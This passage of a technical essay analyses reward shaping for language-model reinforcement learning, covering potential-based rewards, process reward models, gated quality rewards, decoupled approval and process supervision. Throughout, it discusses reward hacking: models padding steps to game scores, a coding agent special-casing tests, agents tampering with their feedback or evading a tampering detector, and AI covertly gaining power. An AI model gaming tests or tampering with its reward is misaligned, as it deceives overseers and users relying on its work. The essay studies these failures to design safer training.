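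The rescaling has a surprising consequence for potentials. *TACO* builds on *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a training method that samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. If $R_i$ is the total reward of response $i$, GRPO reinforces that response in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are over the group.

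Suppose a developer adds an exact potential-based reward at every step, sets the final potential to zero and sums all the rewards over each response. All the responses start from the same prompt, $s_0$, so each total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$. The group mean changes by the same amount and the standard deviation doesn't change, so the formula gives the same $A_i$ as before.

For example, suppose four answers to a prompt with a potential of 0.4 have outcome rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Shaping changes their totals to 0.6, −0.4, −0.4 and 0.6. The mean falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the correct answers are still 0.5 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.5 below it. Because these differences don't change, the potential can't make the model worse or speed up its learning.

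A potential has an effect only if it gives different steps of the same response different amounts of credit. A developer could do this by crediting each step only with the rewards that come after the state in which the model took it. With an exact potential, these rewards add up to $r - \Phi(s_t)$. If the potential correctly reflects a 90% chance of success before a step, a correct answer gives that step a credit of 0.1. If the chance was 10%, the credit is 0.9. This may make learning less noisy without changing the optimum.

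Developers can use the same calculation to test a score they add to each whole response. If the score still affects training after GRPO subtracts the group mean, it is not an exact potential-based reward.

### Why a correctness score is not a potential difference

Most process reward models fail this test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) presents the potential-based form as a guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, but the guarantee doesn't extend to process reward models that lack that form. General descriptions of shaping can make it seem broader than it is. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes shaping as working "without substantially altering the optimal policy", but its examples for language models include rewards for response length, format and style, which are not automatically differences of potentials.

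The same is true of an ordinary score for whether a step is correct. Suppose a process reward model scores two solutions to the same problem, one with three good steps and the right answer, and the other with six plausible steps and the wrong answer. The developer can add up the scores, or treat them as potentials and reward only the changes between them. For the second method, assume the problem starts with a potential of 0.5 and every solution ends with a potential of 0.

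| | Right answer, three steps | Wrong answer, six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores | 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.7 each |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome reward plus step scores | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Outcome reward plus changes in score | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Adding the scores puts the wrong solution ahead, while adding the changes in score keeps the right one ahead by exactly 1. The theorem applies only to adding the changes, and it holds no matter how bad the process reward model is.

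This protection rules out one of the two benefits OpenAI hoped for. Suppose two solutions reach the right answer, but people would endorse the reasoning in only one of them. Rewarding changes in score gives both the same total. A developer who wants the endorsed solution to earn more has to use a reward that is not potential-based, even if only to break ties among correct answers.

The distinction remains even when step checks are perfectly reliable. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained models to write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software verifies every step. If the whole proof is valid, each step scores 1. If it fails, the steps before the first error get one fixed score and the rest get another. They interpret this scheme as an approximation to potential-based shaping, with the chance of completing the proof as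 the potential. But the scores don't cancel along a proof, so shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays unchanged doesn't apply. A step can also be valid without bringing the proof closer to completion.

The scheme still seems to help a little. With 64 attempts per problem, the model STP-Lean solved 59.2% of the problems in the MiniF2F benchmark, up from 56.7%. On ProofNet, a harder benchmark, its result barely changed, at 19.0% compared with 19.1%.

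### How models exploit step scores

A variant of *TACO* shows one way models can game freely added scores. It rewarded the sum of the scores for the answers before and after the tool call, rather than the difference between them. A model could gain by writing a conclusion early in its reasoning, because the answer it gave when interrupted would copy that conclusion. The accuracy of the model trained with the summed reward rose fastest at first, but then levelled off and finished below that of a model with no tool reward. It averaged 67.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 72.0% for the full method. On MathVision, a set of competition problems with diagrams, it scored 31.1%, compared with 35.8% for the full method.

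Taking the difference blocks this trick, since an early conclusion raises both scores equally. (It doesn't block the opposite trick of delaying the answer.)

Summing step scores also causes problems in text-only reasoning. Yang and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues, who identified summation as a primary cause of gaming with process reward models. When every acceptable step adds to the total, a model can always score higher by writing another one. Cheng and colleagues found that using the minimum of the future rewards substantially reduced the problem. With a minimum, extra steps can't make up for a bad one. However, a minimum isn't a difference of potentials either, so the theorem doesn't guarantee which policy it makes optimal.

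### Keeping correctness dominant

Developers who want step scores to have some influence can try to limit it instead. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called PROGRS for doing so. It samples several answers to each problem and divides them into correct and incorrect ones. A fixed process reward model gives each answer an overall score $S_i$, based on averages over short runs of steps, with a deduction where the step scores fluctuate. From each incorrect answer's score, PROGRS subtracts the mean score of all the incorrect answers to that problem:

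$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i - \text{mean}(S_{\text{incorrect}})$$

Correct answers keep their original scores, because centring them too reduced performance in preliminary experiments. Training then reinforces each answer in proportion to $A_i + \lambda \tilde{S}_i$, where $A_i$ is computed from the outcome rewards as in GRPO and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the step scores.

In one of the paper's examples, a model has to maximise a ratio in four positive variables. It assumes that all four are equal and gets 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The process reward model gives this answer a reward of 0.736 because the reasoning is orderly. The mean reward for incorrect answers to this problem is 0.643, so centring on that mean leaves a bonus of only 0.093.

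Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, sampling eight answers per problem. The table gives the percentage of benchmark problems it solved.

| Benchmark | Outcome reward only | With uncentred step scores | With PROGRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.4 | 67.8 | 74.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 48.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| MinervaMath | 14.6 | 20.2 | 22.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.3 | 30.8 | 35.1 |
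| AIME 2024 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.3 | 8.3 | 10.7 |

PROGRS beat the outcome reward alone on five of the six benchmarks. The exception, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, so that difference may be noise. The results were less consistent for a 7-billion-parameter model. With PROGRS, it scored 81.5% on MATH-500, compared with 77.3% for one outcome-only baseline, but it scored only 57.0% on AMC 2023, compared with 66.0% for the same baseline.

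The researchers take the drop without centring as a sign of reward hacking, in which the model writes longer solutions that score well with the process reward model without being correct. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because without centring, responses became longer on four benchmarks but shorter on the other two. Uncentred scores also did better than the outcome reward alone on three benchmarks.

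Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring helps only by making training updates less noisy, without changing the average update. That would be true if they subtracted the same constant from the score of every answer to a problem, but they subtract it only from the incorrect ones. Incorrect answers had an average score of about 0.56, so centring widens the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers by roughly $0.56\lambda$. Part of the improvement may therefore come from effectively having a larger outcome reward. Training with a larger outcome reward and uncentred scores would help separate the two explanations.

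$\lambda$ and the mix of answers in the group determine how much correctness outweighs the step scores. When a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, a small enough $\lambda$ keeps every correct answer ahead of the incorrect ones. When all the answers are wrong, their outcome rewards are equal and $A_i$ is zero, so the model learns from the step scores alone. On hard problems, these scores may be the only guidance available. But training can then make a wrong answer like 3/4 more likely because its reasoning looks better than that of the other wrong answers.

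## A reward for better reasoning among correct answers

One way to keep neat but wrong answers from earning reward is to reward good reasoning only when the final answer is correct. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use such a reward in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*. They report that it improves both models' reasoning and their accuracy, and these gains are fairly convincing. They also claim that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, which is false as stated, although a weaker version of the claim holds.

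### Training on pairs of correct answers

Zhang and colleagues score a whole chain of thought, which they call a *reasoning trace*. They took 64,000 problems in mathematics and science, generated several traces for each with seven open models, and kept only the traces that led to correct answers. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, then compared pairs of traces for the same problem, judging how efficient and how sound each was in its overall structure and its individual steps. Reopening settled questions or jumping to a conclusion, for example, could make a trace lose.

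Long traces are hard to compare directly. The researchers therefore split each one into steps and had the model link every step to the earlier ones it built on. The judge compared summaries of the two structures and, separately, the text of the two main lines of argument. It repeated each comparison in both orders, and only consistent verdicts counted. This left 103,000 pairs for training the Thinking Reward Model, a language model with 8 billion parameters that gives each trace a score $r_t$. Training adjusts the scores so that

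$$P(\text{trace } a \text{ preferred to trace } b) = \sigma\big(r_t(a) - r_t(b)\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The trained model agreed with the judge on 88.6% of held-out pairs. Human experts labelled 400 pairs and agreed with the judge on 90.0% of those where they had a preference. The labels therefore seem to reflect more than the quirks of one judge, though the models that wrote these traces had not been trained to get high scores from the scorer.

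Zhang and colleagues left out wrong answers because including them made the comparisons ambiguous. A judge might have to choose between a well-organised trace with one small error that leads to a wrong answer and a trace full of illogical shortcuts that happens to reach the right one. When every trace reaches the right answer, the judge doesn't have to weigh reasoning against results.

### The gated reward and its results

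During training, a separate checker decides whether the final answer is correct. Let $c$ be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and let $q = \sigma(r_t)$ be the quality score. The reward is

$$R = c\,(1 - w + w\,q)$$

where $w$ is the weight on quality, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.2. A wrong answer earns 0 however good the reasoning looks, and a correct answer earns between 0.8 and 1. Correctness acts as a gate that the quality score has to pass through.

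They trained three models with this reward and compared them with the same models trained on correctness alone. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on five benchmarks of science and general reasoning and five of mathematics.

| Model | Science, correctness only | Science, gated reward | Mathematics, correctness only | Mathematics, gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
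| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9 | 31.1 | 44.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9 | 31.8 | 20.4 | 24.2 |

The gated reward did better in 29 of the 30 individual comparisons, so the improvement is unlikely to be a fluke of one benchmark. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from judging quality well. The researchers also tried the same gate with scores from an older process reward model, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, which agreed with the judge's preferences on only 62.5% of the held-out pairs. Those gated scores still beat correctness alone on all six averages, though usually by a smaller margin than the Thinking Reward Model's. Some of the benefit may come from having any informative way to tell correct answers apart, since a reward for correctness alone gives the model no training signal once all its answers to a problem are right.

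The evidence that the reasoning itself improved is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found that their trained models usually won pairwise comparisons of reasoning quality, but the judge was again DeepSeek-V3.2, applying the criteria that had produced the training labels. The wins therefore show that the models learned what they were rewarded for, but not that an independent reader would prefer their reasoning.

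### The claim that the optimal policies stay the same

The proof in the paper's appendix uses potential-based shaping. The potential of an unfinished trace is its quality score, counted only if the final answer is correct, and the potential of the bare problem is zero. The changes in potential along a trace then add up to the quality score of the finished trace, because the intermediate terms cancel. That sum is the bonus given in training, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the 1999 theorem applies to it.

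The theorem covers it only if the final potential is zero, and here the final potential is the entire bonus. It is the leftover term that Grześ showed can change which policy is best. The appendix's proof subtracts each state's potential from the value of the actions available there, but no actions remain once the trace is finished. The value of a final state has to be zero, as Grześ points out, so the subtraction has nothing to act on. Setting the final potential to zero would repair the proof, but every bonus would then add up to nothing. (The proposed potential also depends on whether the answer will turn out to be correct, which an unfinished trace doesn't yet determine.)

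Two correct traces are enough for a counterexample. If one has a quality score of 0.9 and the other 0.1, they earn

$$1 - 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

Under a reward for correctness alone, both traces earn 1, and a policy that always writes either one is optimal. Under the gated reward, a policy that always writes the second trace is no longer optimal. This change is intended, because a reward that left the two tied would not reinforce better reasoning over worse.

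The gated reward may remove some policies from the optimal set, but under two assumptions it can't add one that makes mistakes, so it is a tie-breaking reward. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) proves this for a reward of the same form that favors brevity. The proof assumes that every problem has at least one correct response among those the model could write, and that training can give the responses any probabilities at all. Any correct response earns more than any wrong one, so the best policy puts all its probability on correct responses.

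### When success is uncertain

The second assumption is a strong one. A real model can't simply decide to be right. It can choose an approach, such as a short elegant argument or a laborious check of every case, and each approach succeeds with some probability. If a policy is correct with probability $p$ and its correct answers have average quality $\bar{q}$, its value under the gated reward is

$$p\,(1 - w + w\,\bar{q})$$

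Suppose the elegant approach is right 80% of the time with quality 0.9, and the laborious one is right 90% of the time with quality 0.1. Their values are $0.8 \times 0.98 = 0.784$ and $0.9 \times 0.82 = 0.738$. The elegant approach is now optimal even though it gets twice as many problems wrong. Wrong answers receive no reward, but the quality bonus on the right answers outweighs the extra failures.

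The loss in accuracy is limited because the bracket always lies between $1 - w$ and 1. The new optimal policy must therefore be correct at least $1 - w$ times as often as the most accurate one. With $w = 0.2$ and a best attainable accuracy of 90%, the optimal policy under the gated reward is right at least 72% of the time.

*SAIL-RL* (2025), a method for training models that reason about images, sets no such minimum reward for correct answers. Its main reward multiplies the score for the answer by one for the quality of the thinking and another for whether the model rightly judged that the problem needed thinking. If any of the three is zero, so is the product, so a lucky guess earns none of the main reward, whereas Zhang and colleagues would still give it at least 0.8. This changes the objective from being right to being right for good reasons, and a policy can give up any amount of accuracy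 to earn a higher reward.

How often quality and accuracy conflict in practice depends on what the score measures. The Thinking Reward Model's scores tend to be higher for correct answers, although its training data contained no wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write 16 traces for each problem in the AIME 2024 competition and kept the one with the highest score, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 64.0%. Even so, putting more weight on quality by raising $w$ from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average from 31.1% to 28.1% in science and from 46.1% to 43.8% in mathematics, roughly what rewarding correctness alone had achieved.

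Brevity conflicts with accuracy more directly. Arora and Zanette shortened a model's answers to the MATH problems by 30%, which lowered accuracy by one percentage point, and accuracy fell further as they gave brevity more weight. *DLER* (2025) compared several length penalties under the same improved training method and found that changing the penalty only moved the model along the same trade-off curve between accuracy and length.

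### How small a tie-breaking reward has to be

Many developers simply add a small bonus to the outcome reward instead of gating it. How small does it have to be to only break ties? Let $V^*$ be the best outcome value that any policy achieves and $V_2$ the next-best value. Suppose a policy's average bonus always lies between $b$ and $b + \rho$, so that $\rho$ is the range of the bonus. In the worst case, the outcome-optimal policies get the smallest bonus and a next-best policy gets the largest. The outcome-optimal ones still win if

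$$V^* + b > V_2 + b + \rho, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \rho < V^* - V_2$$

The range of the bonus must be smaller than the gap between the best and next-best outcome values. If it is larger, the bonus can be awarded in a way that makes a worse policy optimal. A policy that chooses at random between the best and next-best policies has an outcome value between theirs, but this doesn't change the requirement, because its total reward is also an average of theirs and can't exceed both.

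The condition compares the average outcomes of policies, so a bonus much smaller than the gap between a right and a wrong answer can still change which policy scores higher. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and adds 0.1 for good formatting, whether or not the answer is correct. A policy that is right 85% of the time and always formats its answers well averages 0.95, while one that is right 90% of the time and never formats them well averages 0.90. Good formatting seldom reduces accuracy much, so this particular bonus is probably harmless.

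A term can also be much larger than its description suggests. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measures an answer's length as a fraction of the maximum, then adds it to the reward if long answers to that question have been more accurate and subtracts it if short ones have. The paper calls correctness the principal term and length "only a secondary shaping signal", but the length term can vary by a full point, as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Where the method favours length, a policy that always writes the maximum and is right half the time averages a reward of 1.5, while one that writes half as much and is right 90% of the time averages 1.4. The choice of direction usually makes length and accuracy agree, but the length term is too large to protect accuracy when they conflict.

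A developer could keep the two rewards separate instead of combining them. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that learn separate values for each reward. In every state, such an agent first keeps the actions whose value under the first reward is within a small tolerance of the best, then uses the second reward to choose among them. The second reward only breaks ties, so its size no longer matters. However, the tolerance has to be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that one can't generally know this in advance. Setting the tolerance therefore raises the same problem of an unknown gap as setting the size of a bonus.

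For a neural network there may be no gap, since training can change its accuracy by arbitrarily small amounts. Any bonus might then reduce accuracy, but by the same reasoning, the new optimum's outcome value can't fall below $V^* - \rho$. A developer who doesn't know the gap can at least set $\rho$ to the largest loss they would accept.

### Why a small weight can have a large effect in training

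These bounds describe the optimal policy, and training may end up somewhere much worse. With GRPO, which Zhang and colleagues use, one cause is the division by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers in a group are correct, the gated reward of answer $i$ is $1 - w + w q_i$, and its normalised advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{w\,(q_i - \text{mean}(q))}{w\,\text{std}(q)} = \frac{q_i - \text{mean}(q)}{\text{std}(q)}$$

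On problems the model always solves, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the bonus's weight, so a bonus of 0.001 affects training as much as one of 0.2. The weight does matter in groups that mix right and wrong answers, where the difference in correctness makes up most of the standard deviation. If all the answers are wrong, they all get zero reward and the model learns nothing from them. The gate therefore at least avoids rewarding the best-looking mistake, whereas PROGRS can reward it.

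Arora and Zanette noticed this cancellation in their work on brevity. With normalisation, answers shortened too fast and accuracy dropped sharply, so they stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, kept the division and paid a brevity bonus of up to 0.3 to correct answers only. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which started at 88.8% accuracy on MATH-500, in two runs with different random seeds. One run ended at 84.4% with answers less than half as long. In the other, accuracy fell to 59.6% and the average answer shrank from 5,553 tokens to 591.

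Both runs gave the extra reward only to correct answers, so a perfectly flexible model would still have had a fully accurate optimum. Zhang and colleagues saw no such collapse, but they trained for only 300 steps, and the run that later collapsed for Lee and colleagues still had an accuracy of 87.8% after 400 steps. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, and rewarding good reasoning may be less dangerous than rewarding short answers, but a longer run of Zhang and colleagues' experiment would be worth doing.

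### What tie-breaking can do for safety

Tie-breaking is enough for safety if at least one outcome-optimal policy is safe and the overseer can recognise it. The first condition holds for the coding agent when repairing the bug and special-casing both always pass the tests. A very small bonus for honest work is then enough, and a small bonus limits the harm a mistaken overseer can do elsewhere.

Recognising the safe policy can be hard. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward for well-organised reasoning. Half of the reward depended on whether the trace was longer than 20 characters, and the rest on numbered lists and words such as "first" and "therefore". It made the output more readable at first but often led to reward hacking. The Thinking Reward Model distinguishes good reasoning from bad far better, but a coding agent might still learn to describe a special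 case as a repair. If the overseer believes the description, the bonus breaks the tie in favour of the unsafe policy.

If every outcome-optimal policy is unsafe, no tie-breaking reward can help, however good the overseer is. This happens with the harder bug, where repairs pass the tests 80% of the time and special-casing always passes. The table shows the gated reward for quality scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

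| | Pass rate | Quality | Value with $w = 0.2$ | Value with $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 80% | 0.9 | 0.784 | 0.76 |
| Special-casing | 100% | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

With the weight that Zhang and colleagues use, special-casing remains optimal. Repair overtakes it once $w$ exceeds about 0.24. The same reversal occurred in the mathematics example, where a less accurate policy won because its reasoning looked better. That was a defect because the developer trusted the answer check. Here the developer wants the reversal, but the reward is then no longer breaking ties. If the overseer's scores are wrong, a weight of $w = 0.5$ could also favour a policy that passes the tests half as often as the best one.

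The right weight also depends on the bug. If repairs pass only half the time, their value at $w = 0.5$ is 0.475 and special-casing is optimal again. If the agent can't repair the bug, no weight below 1 stops special-casing from beating an honest report of failure. The report earns 0 because it doesn't pass the tests, while special-casing earns at least $1 - w$ however low its quality score. Even multiplying quality by correctness, as in *SAIL-RL*, could at most reduce the reward for special-casing to 0 and leave the two tied. To make the honest report the best option, the developer would have to reward it even though the tests fail, or penalise special-casing even though they pass.

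## Ought's proposal to supervise process instead of outcomes

A developer can avoid rewarding special-casing by not rewarding the agent for passing the tests. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun proposed roughly this in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). People would judge whether each step was sensible, and the final result would play little or no part in training.

### From outcomes to process

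Ought places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At the outcome-based end, training adjusts every part of a system to improve the final result. One example is MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi. Training tuned its network for predicting the next state together with its other networks to obtain reward. The prediction network therefore need not represent the game in a way a person would recognise, even though it looks like a model of the world that people could inspect.

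At the process-based end of the spectrum, people divide a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning in each part. Engineers likewise expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, even though they had not watched similar telescopes deploy.

Many systems fall between supervising process and supervising outcomes. An AI business adviser could learn to prefer whatever decisions led to high returns, or it could imitate decisions that looked good to a human supervisor in advance. A mixed system would find several decisions that looked about equally good in advance and choose the one with the best predicted results. This reverses the roles in tie-breaking, since the supervisor's judgement comes first and the predicted outcome only decides between close alternatives.

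Ought's first main argument, of two, for staying near the process-based end is that capable systems will eventually game outcome measures. Nobody can write down an objective such as avoiding all side effects that people would dislike if they understood them, so developers use proxies, which can't fully distinguish good results from results that only seem good. A capable enough system will end up corrupting a sensor or an institution if that is an easier way to score well than doing the task.

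The other argument is that many important tasks have no outcome that anyone can measure in time to train on. A developer can't wait 30 years to find out whether a forecast was right. Ought's example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A system could search for studies, discard those with unsuitable participants or a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. People can check each step even if they never learn whether the advice was correct.

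### Why policy invariance would defeat the purpose

Both arguments require the process reward to replace the objective. If a system can game the outcome measure, a potential-based step reward leaves gaming optimal. If there is no outcome measure, all policies tie at zero, and a potential-based reward leaves them tied, so the agent has nothing to learn.

The replacement is an *approval reward*, which measures how good an action looks to an overseer before anyone sees its consequences. Suppose the coding agent faces a bug it can't repair, and the overseer gives an honest report of failure 0.7 and special-casing 0.1. The honest report is now the best action. Zhang and colleagues' gated reward could not make it the best action at any weight below 1. But if the overseer gives 0.9 to an impressive rewrite that breaks the program, the rewrite becomes the best action, and test results won't correct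 the mistake.

### Keeping the agent from corrupting its feedback

An agent might also gain approval by interfering with how approval reaches it. If the coding agent can edit the file that stores its scores, it can raise them even if no one approves of its work. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls this tampering and proposes a way to remove the incentive for it.

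Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the overseer's approval of action $k$ in state $s$. The agent takes an action $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$, and then receives the score

$$\tilde{d} = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

where $c_{s'}$ is the amount by which the new state corrupts the score. In ordinary approval training, the overseer rates the action that the agent took, so $k = a$. An action that corrupts the score enough will therefore look good even if the overseer disapproves of it.

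With *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to score the other, and training uses the score only to adjust how likely the agent is to choose the scored action.

In one of the paper's examples, the overseer gives a good action 1 and a tampering action 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, the average scores are as follows.

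| | Good action | Tampering action |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | $1 + 10p$ | $10p$ |

With decoupling, the good action stays ahead by 1 for any value of $p$. The agent may still tamper at first, but this raises the average score equally for every action it might ask about, so the corruption cancels when actions are compared, as $\Phi(s)$ does in potential-based shaping. Uesato and colleagues prove that for policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, the average update is the same as with uncorrupted approval.

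Q-learning also needs a correction because the policy changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the agent tampers more and also asks about tampering more, so inflated scores tend to coincide with questions about tampering. Uesato and colleagues compensate by making larger updates for actions that the agent rarely asks about. They ran each method 100 times on the two-action example. The agent favoured the good action on more than 80% of steps in 98 of the runs with the correction, 15 without it and none with ordinary approval.

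These results assume that corruption adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings. The coding agent might, for example, edit the overseer's guidelines so that they recommend special-casing. That would raise the score for special-casing in particular, which decoupling would not cancel. They suspect the method could still work if the agent rarely took such actions, but they leave the proof to future work.

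### A test with movable feedback

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the agent's feedback, and the agent could move the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
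| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Switching to approval produced most of the reduction in tampering, even without decoupling. The approval agents looked only one step ahead, so they had no reason to seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling reduced tampering further. With policy gradients, the tampering rate fell to that of an agent with secure rewards, which suggests that the remaining cases were mostly accidental.

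The researchers also tried penalising tampering. They trained a detector that caught every tampering episode by an agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes.

The high returns are weak evidence of how well human approval would work. The "overseer" was a neural network that had learned the task from the true, secure rewards, so its approval already reflected what outcome feedback teaches. Training also took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

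### Karnofsky's version

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, took up Ought's idea in 2022. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), Steven Byrnes tried to work out which parts of Karnofsky's version make it safer. He at first thought its appeal was that people can read the steps and know what the AI is doing. This didn't persuade him, because every readable step is itself the outcome of thinking that people may not be able to see.

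After a long exchange with Karnofsky, Byrnes concluded that this version of process supervision doesn't require the AI's thinking to be readable. The AI may think for five hours in a way nobody understands, as long as it has no access to the internet or to people during that time. It then proposes a step, such as sending an email. An overseer sometimes audits the proposal before anyone carries it out, and the resulting training signal affects only the thinking the AI has done since the previous step. Karnofsky specifies in his Alignment Forum comments that if there is no audit, the step goes ahead and produces no training signal.

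The real consequences of an action therefore never feed back into training. Uesato and colleagues describe a similar scheme in which a person rates every action before the agent takes it, but they consider it impractical. Auditing only a sample of steps makes it cheaper. (MONA is a later formal version of this approach.)

Byrnes thinks the scheme solves one specific problem. An AI might gain a little money, influence or computer access without anyone noticing, and do its task better as a result. Outcome-based training would reinforce this behavior, and over time the AI could become skilled at seeking power. Auditing proposals before execution prevents that reinforcement. The audits still train the AI to make its proposals look better than they are, but Byrnes tentatively accepts Karnofsky's view that this habit is not the sort that leads to an AI takeover.

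Byrnes considers the scheme modestly helpful but not a complete solution, because an AI could behave well throughout training and still have goals that lead it to seize power later. Predicting a plan's long-term effects helps an AI predict what an auditor will think of the plan. Byrnes therefore expects the AI to develop some preferences about those effects, even though training rewards only the next audit. In a reply that Byrnes quotes, Karnofsky accepts that this could happen but thinks it noticeably less likely than trouble from training that reinforces unintended outcomes. Neither has experimental evidence that would settle the question. Byrnes also assumes that advanced AI will learn somewhat like a human brain, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models.

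### No promise about performance

Under their assumptions, decoupled approval and Karnofsky's version both keep training from favouring an action because it corrupts the feedback or has harmful consequences that raise a later score. Neither guarantees that the actions an overseer approves of will work.

Even a good overseer can leave a large gap. Suppose approval estimates the chance that the task will end well if the agent takes an action and then continues optimally, and each estimate is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. The agent may choose an action that the overseer overrates by $\varepsilon$ over one that the overseer underrates by $\varepsilon$, so each choice can cost up to $2\varepsilon$. Over $N$ steps, the loss compared with the best policy satisfies

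$$V^* - V^{\pi} \leq 2\varepsilon N$$

For a task of 50 steps and errors of at most 0.01, the bound is 1, the difference between certain success and certain failure, so it rules out no outcome. Errors would seldom combine to cause a loss that large. The gated reward, by contrast, limits how much accuracy its optimal policy can lose.

### The cost of giving up outcome feedback

Byrnes expects this loss of performance to be very large for advanced AI, perhaps so large that the AI can't do anything significant. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper steel. An auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell whether the question is crucial or pointless. But the auditor would have to favour it over perhaps a million similar proposals that don't advance the project, not just find it reasonable, because the AI has no other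 reason to choose the useful one.

More thorough audits, with help from other AI systems, would reduce the loss in performance, but Byrnes thinks the auditors might have to redo much of the project. He also says that process supervision might not reduce the performance of 2023 systems, and might even improve it. The comparison on grade-school mathematics by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues fits this, since step feedback gave about as many correct final answers as outcome feedback. However, people can check a short word problem far more easily than an aeroplane design.

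Some of the lost performance may also have been unwanted. If a coding agent's pass rate falls because it no longer special-cases tests, the developer has lost nothing of value. The loss matters when an agent fails to do useful work because the overseer doesn't recognise its merit.

Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Ought's post, argued that people's limited time for supervision may be better spent on specifying the outcome. He doubted that process-based systems become easier to understand as they grow. If he knew what outcome a system had been optimised for and in what environment, he thought he could predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Searching automatically for inputs that make the learned system fail is probably also easier.

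For the coding agent, this would mean writing better hidden tests. That seems a good use of time when people can make a test harder to cheat than to pass honestly, since one test can then check any number of runs. But it doesn't help with a 30-year forecast, because nobody can measure the outcome in time. Vendrov's comparison with a large program also applies more to Ought's systems of many understandable parts than to Karnofsky's version, where people audit proposals and don't need to understand the system that produced them.

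### The pull back towards outcomes

Developers who start with process supervision may not keep to it. Ought concedes that training a whole system on a single metric will almost always improve that metric. An operator might begin with parts that each have a clear job, then tune them to raise the overall score until they no longer do those jobs. Ought suggests that a process-based system could resist this by including an evaluator that rejects changes that blur the parts' roles.

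Vendrov asked why operators would include such an evaluator when they face strong pressure to improve results. He thought modular systems were more likely to survive because of cost, since many robot makers could share the expense of training one general vision network. Another commenter replied that operators have their own reason to be cautious, because a system tuned only on training outcomes may fail in unfamiliar conditions. That risk may not restrain them if they see the better score immediately and the failure comes much later.

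Developers can also reintroduce outcome measures when they choose which model to release, even if they leave those measures out of the reward. Suppose a developer trains ten coding agents on approval alone and then releases the one that passes the most tests. If one of the agents has learned to special-case the tests, the developer may well release that one.

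## MONA: training on approval with a short horizon

Ought's proposal and Karnofsky's version of it both leave open how a developer would train a language-model agent on approval. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a concrete method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Training reinforces each step only for the reward it receives at that step, which includes an overseer's approval based on the step's expected later effects. The developer can keep an outcome reward, but it reinforces only the step at which it arrives.

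### From the full horizon to a single step

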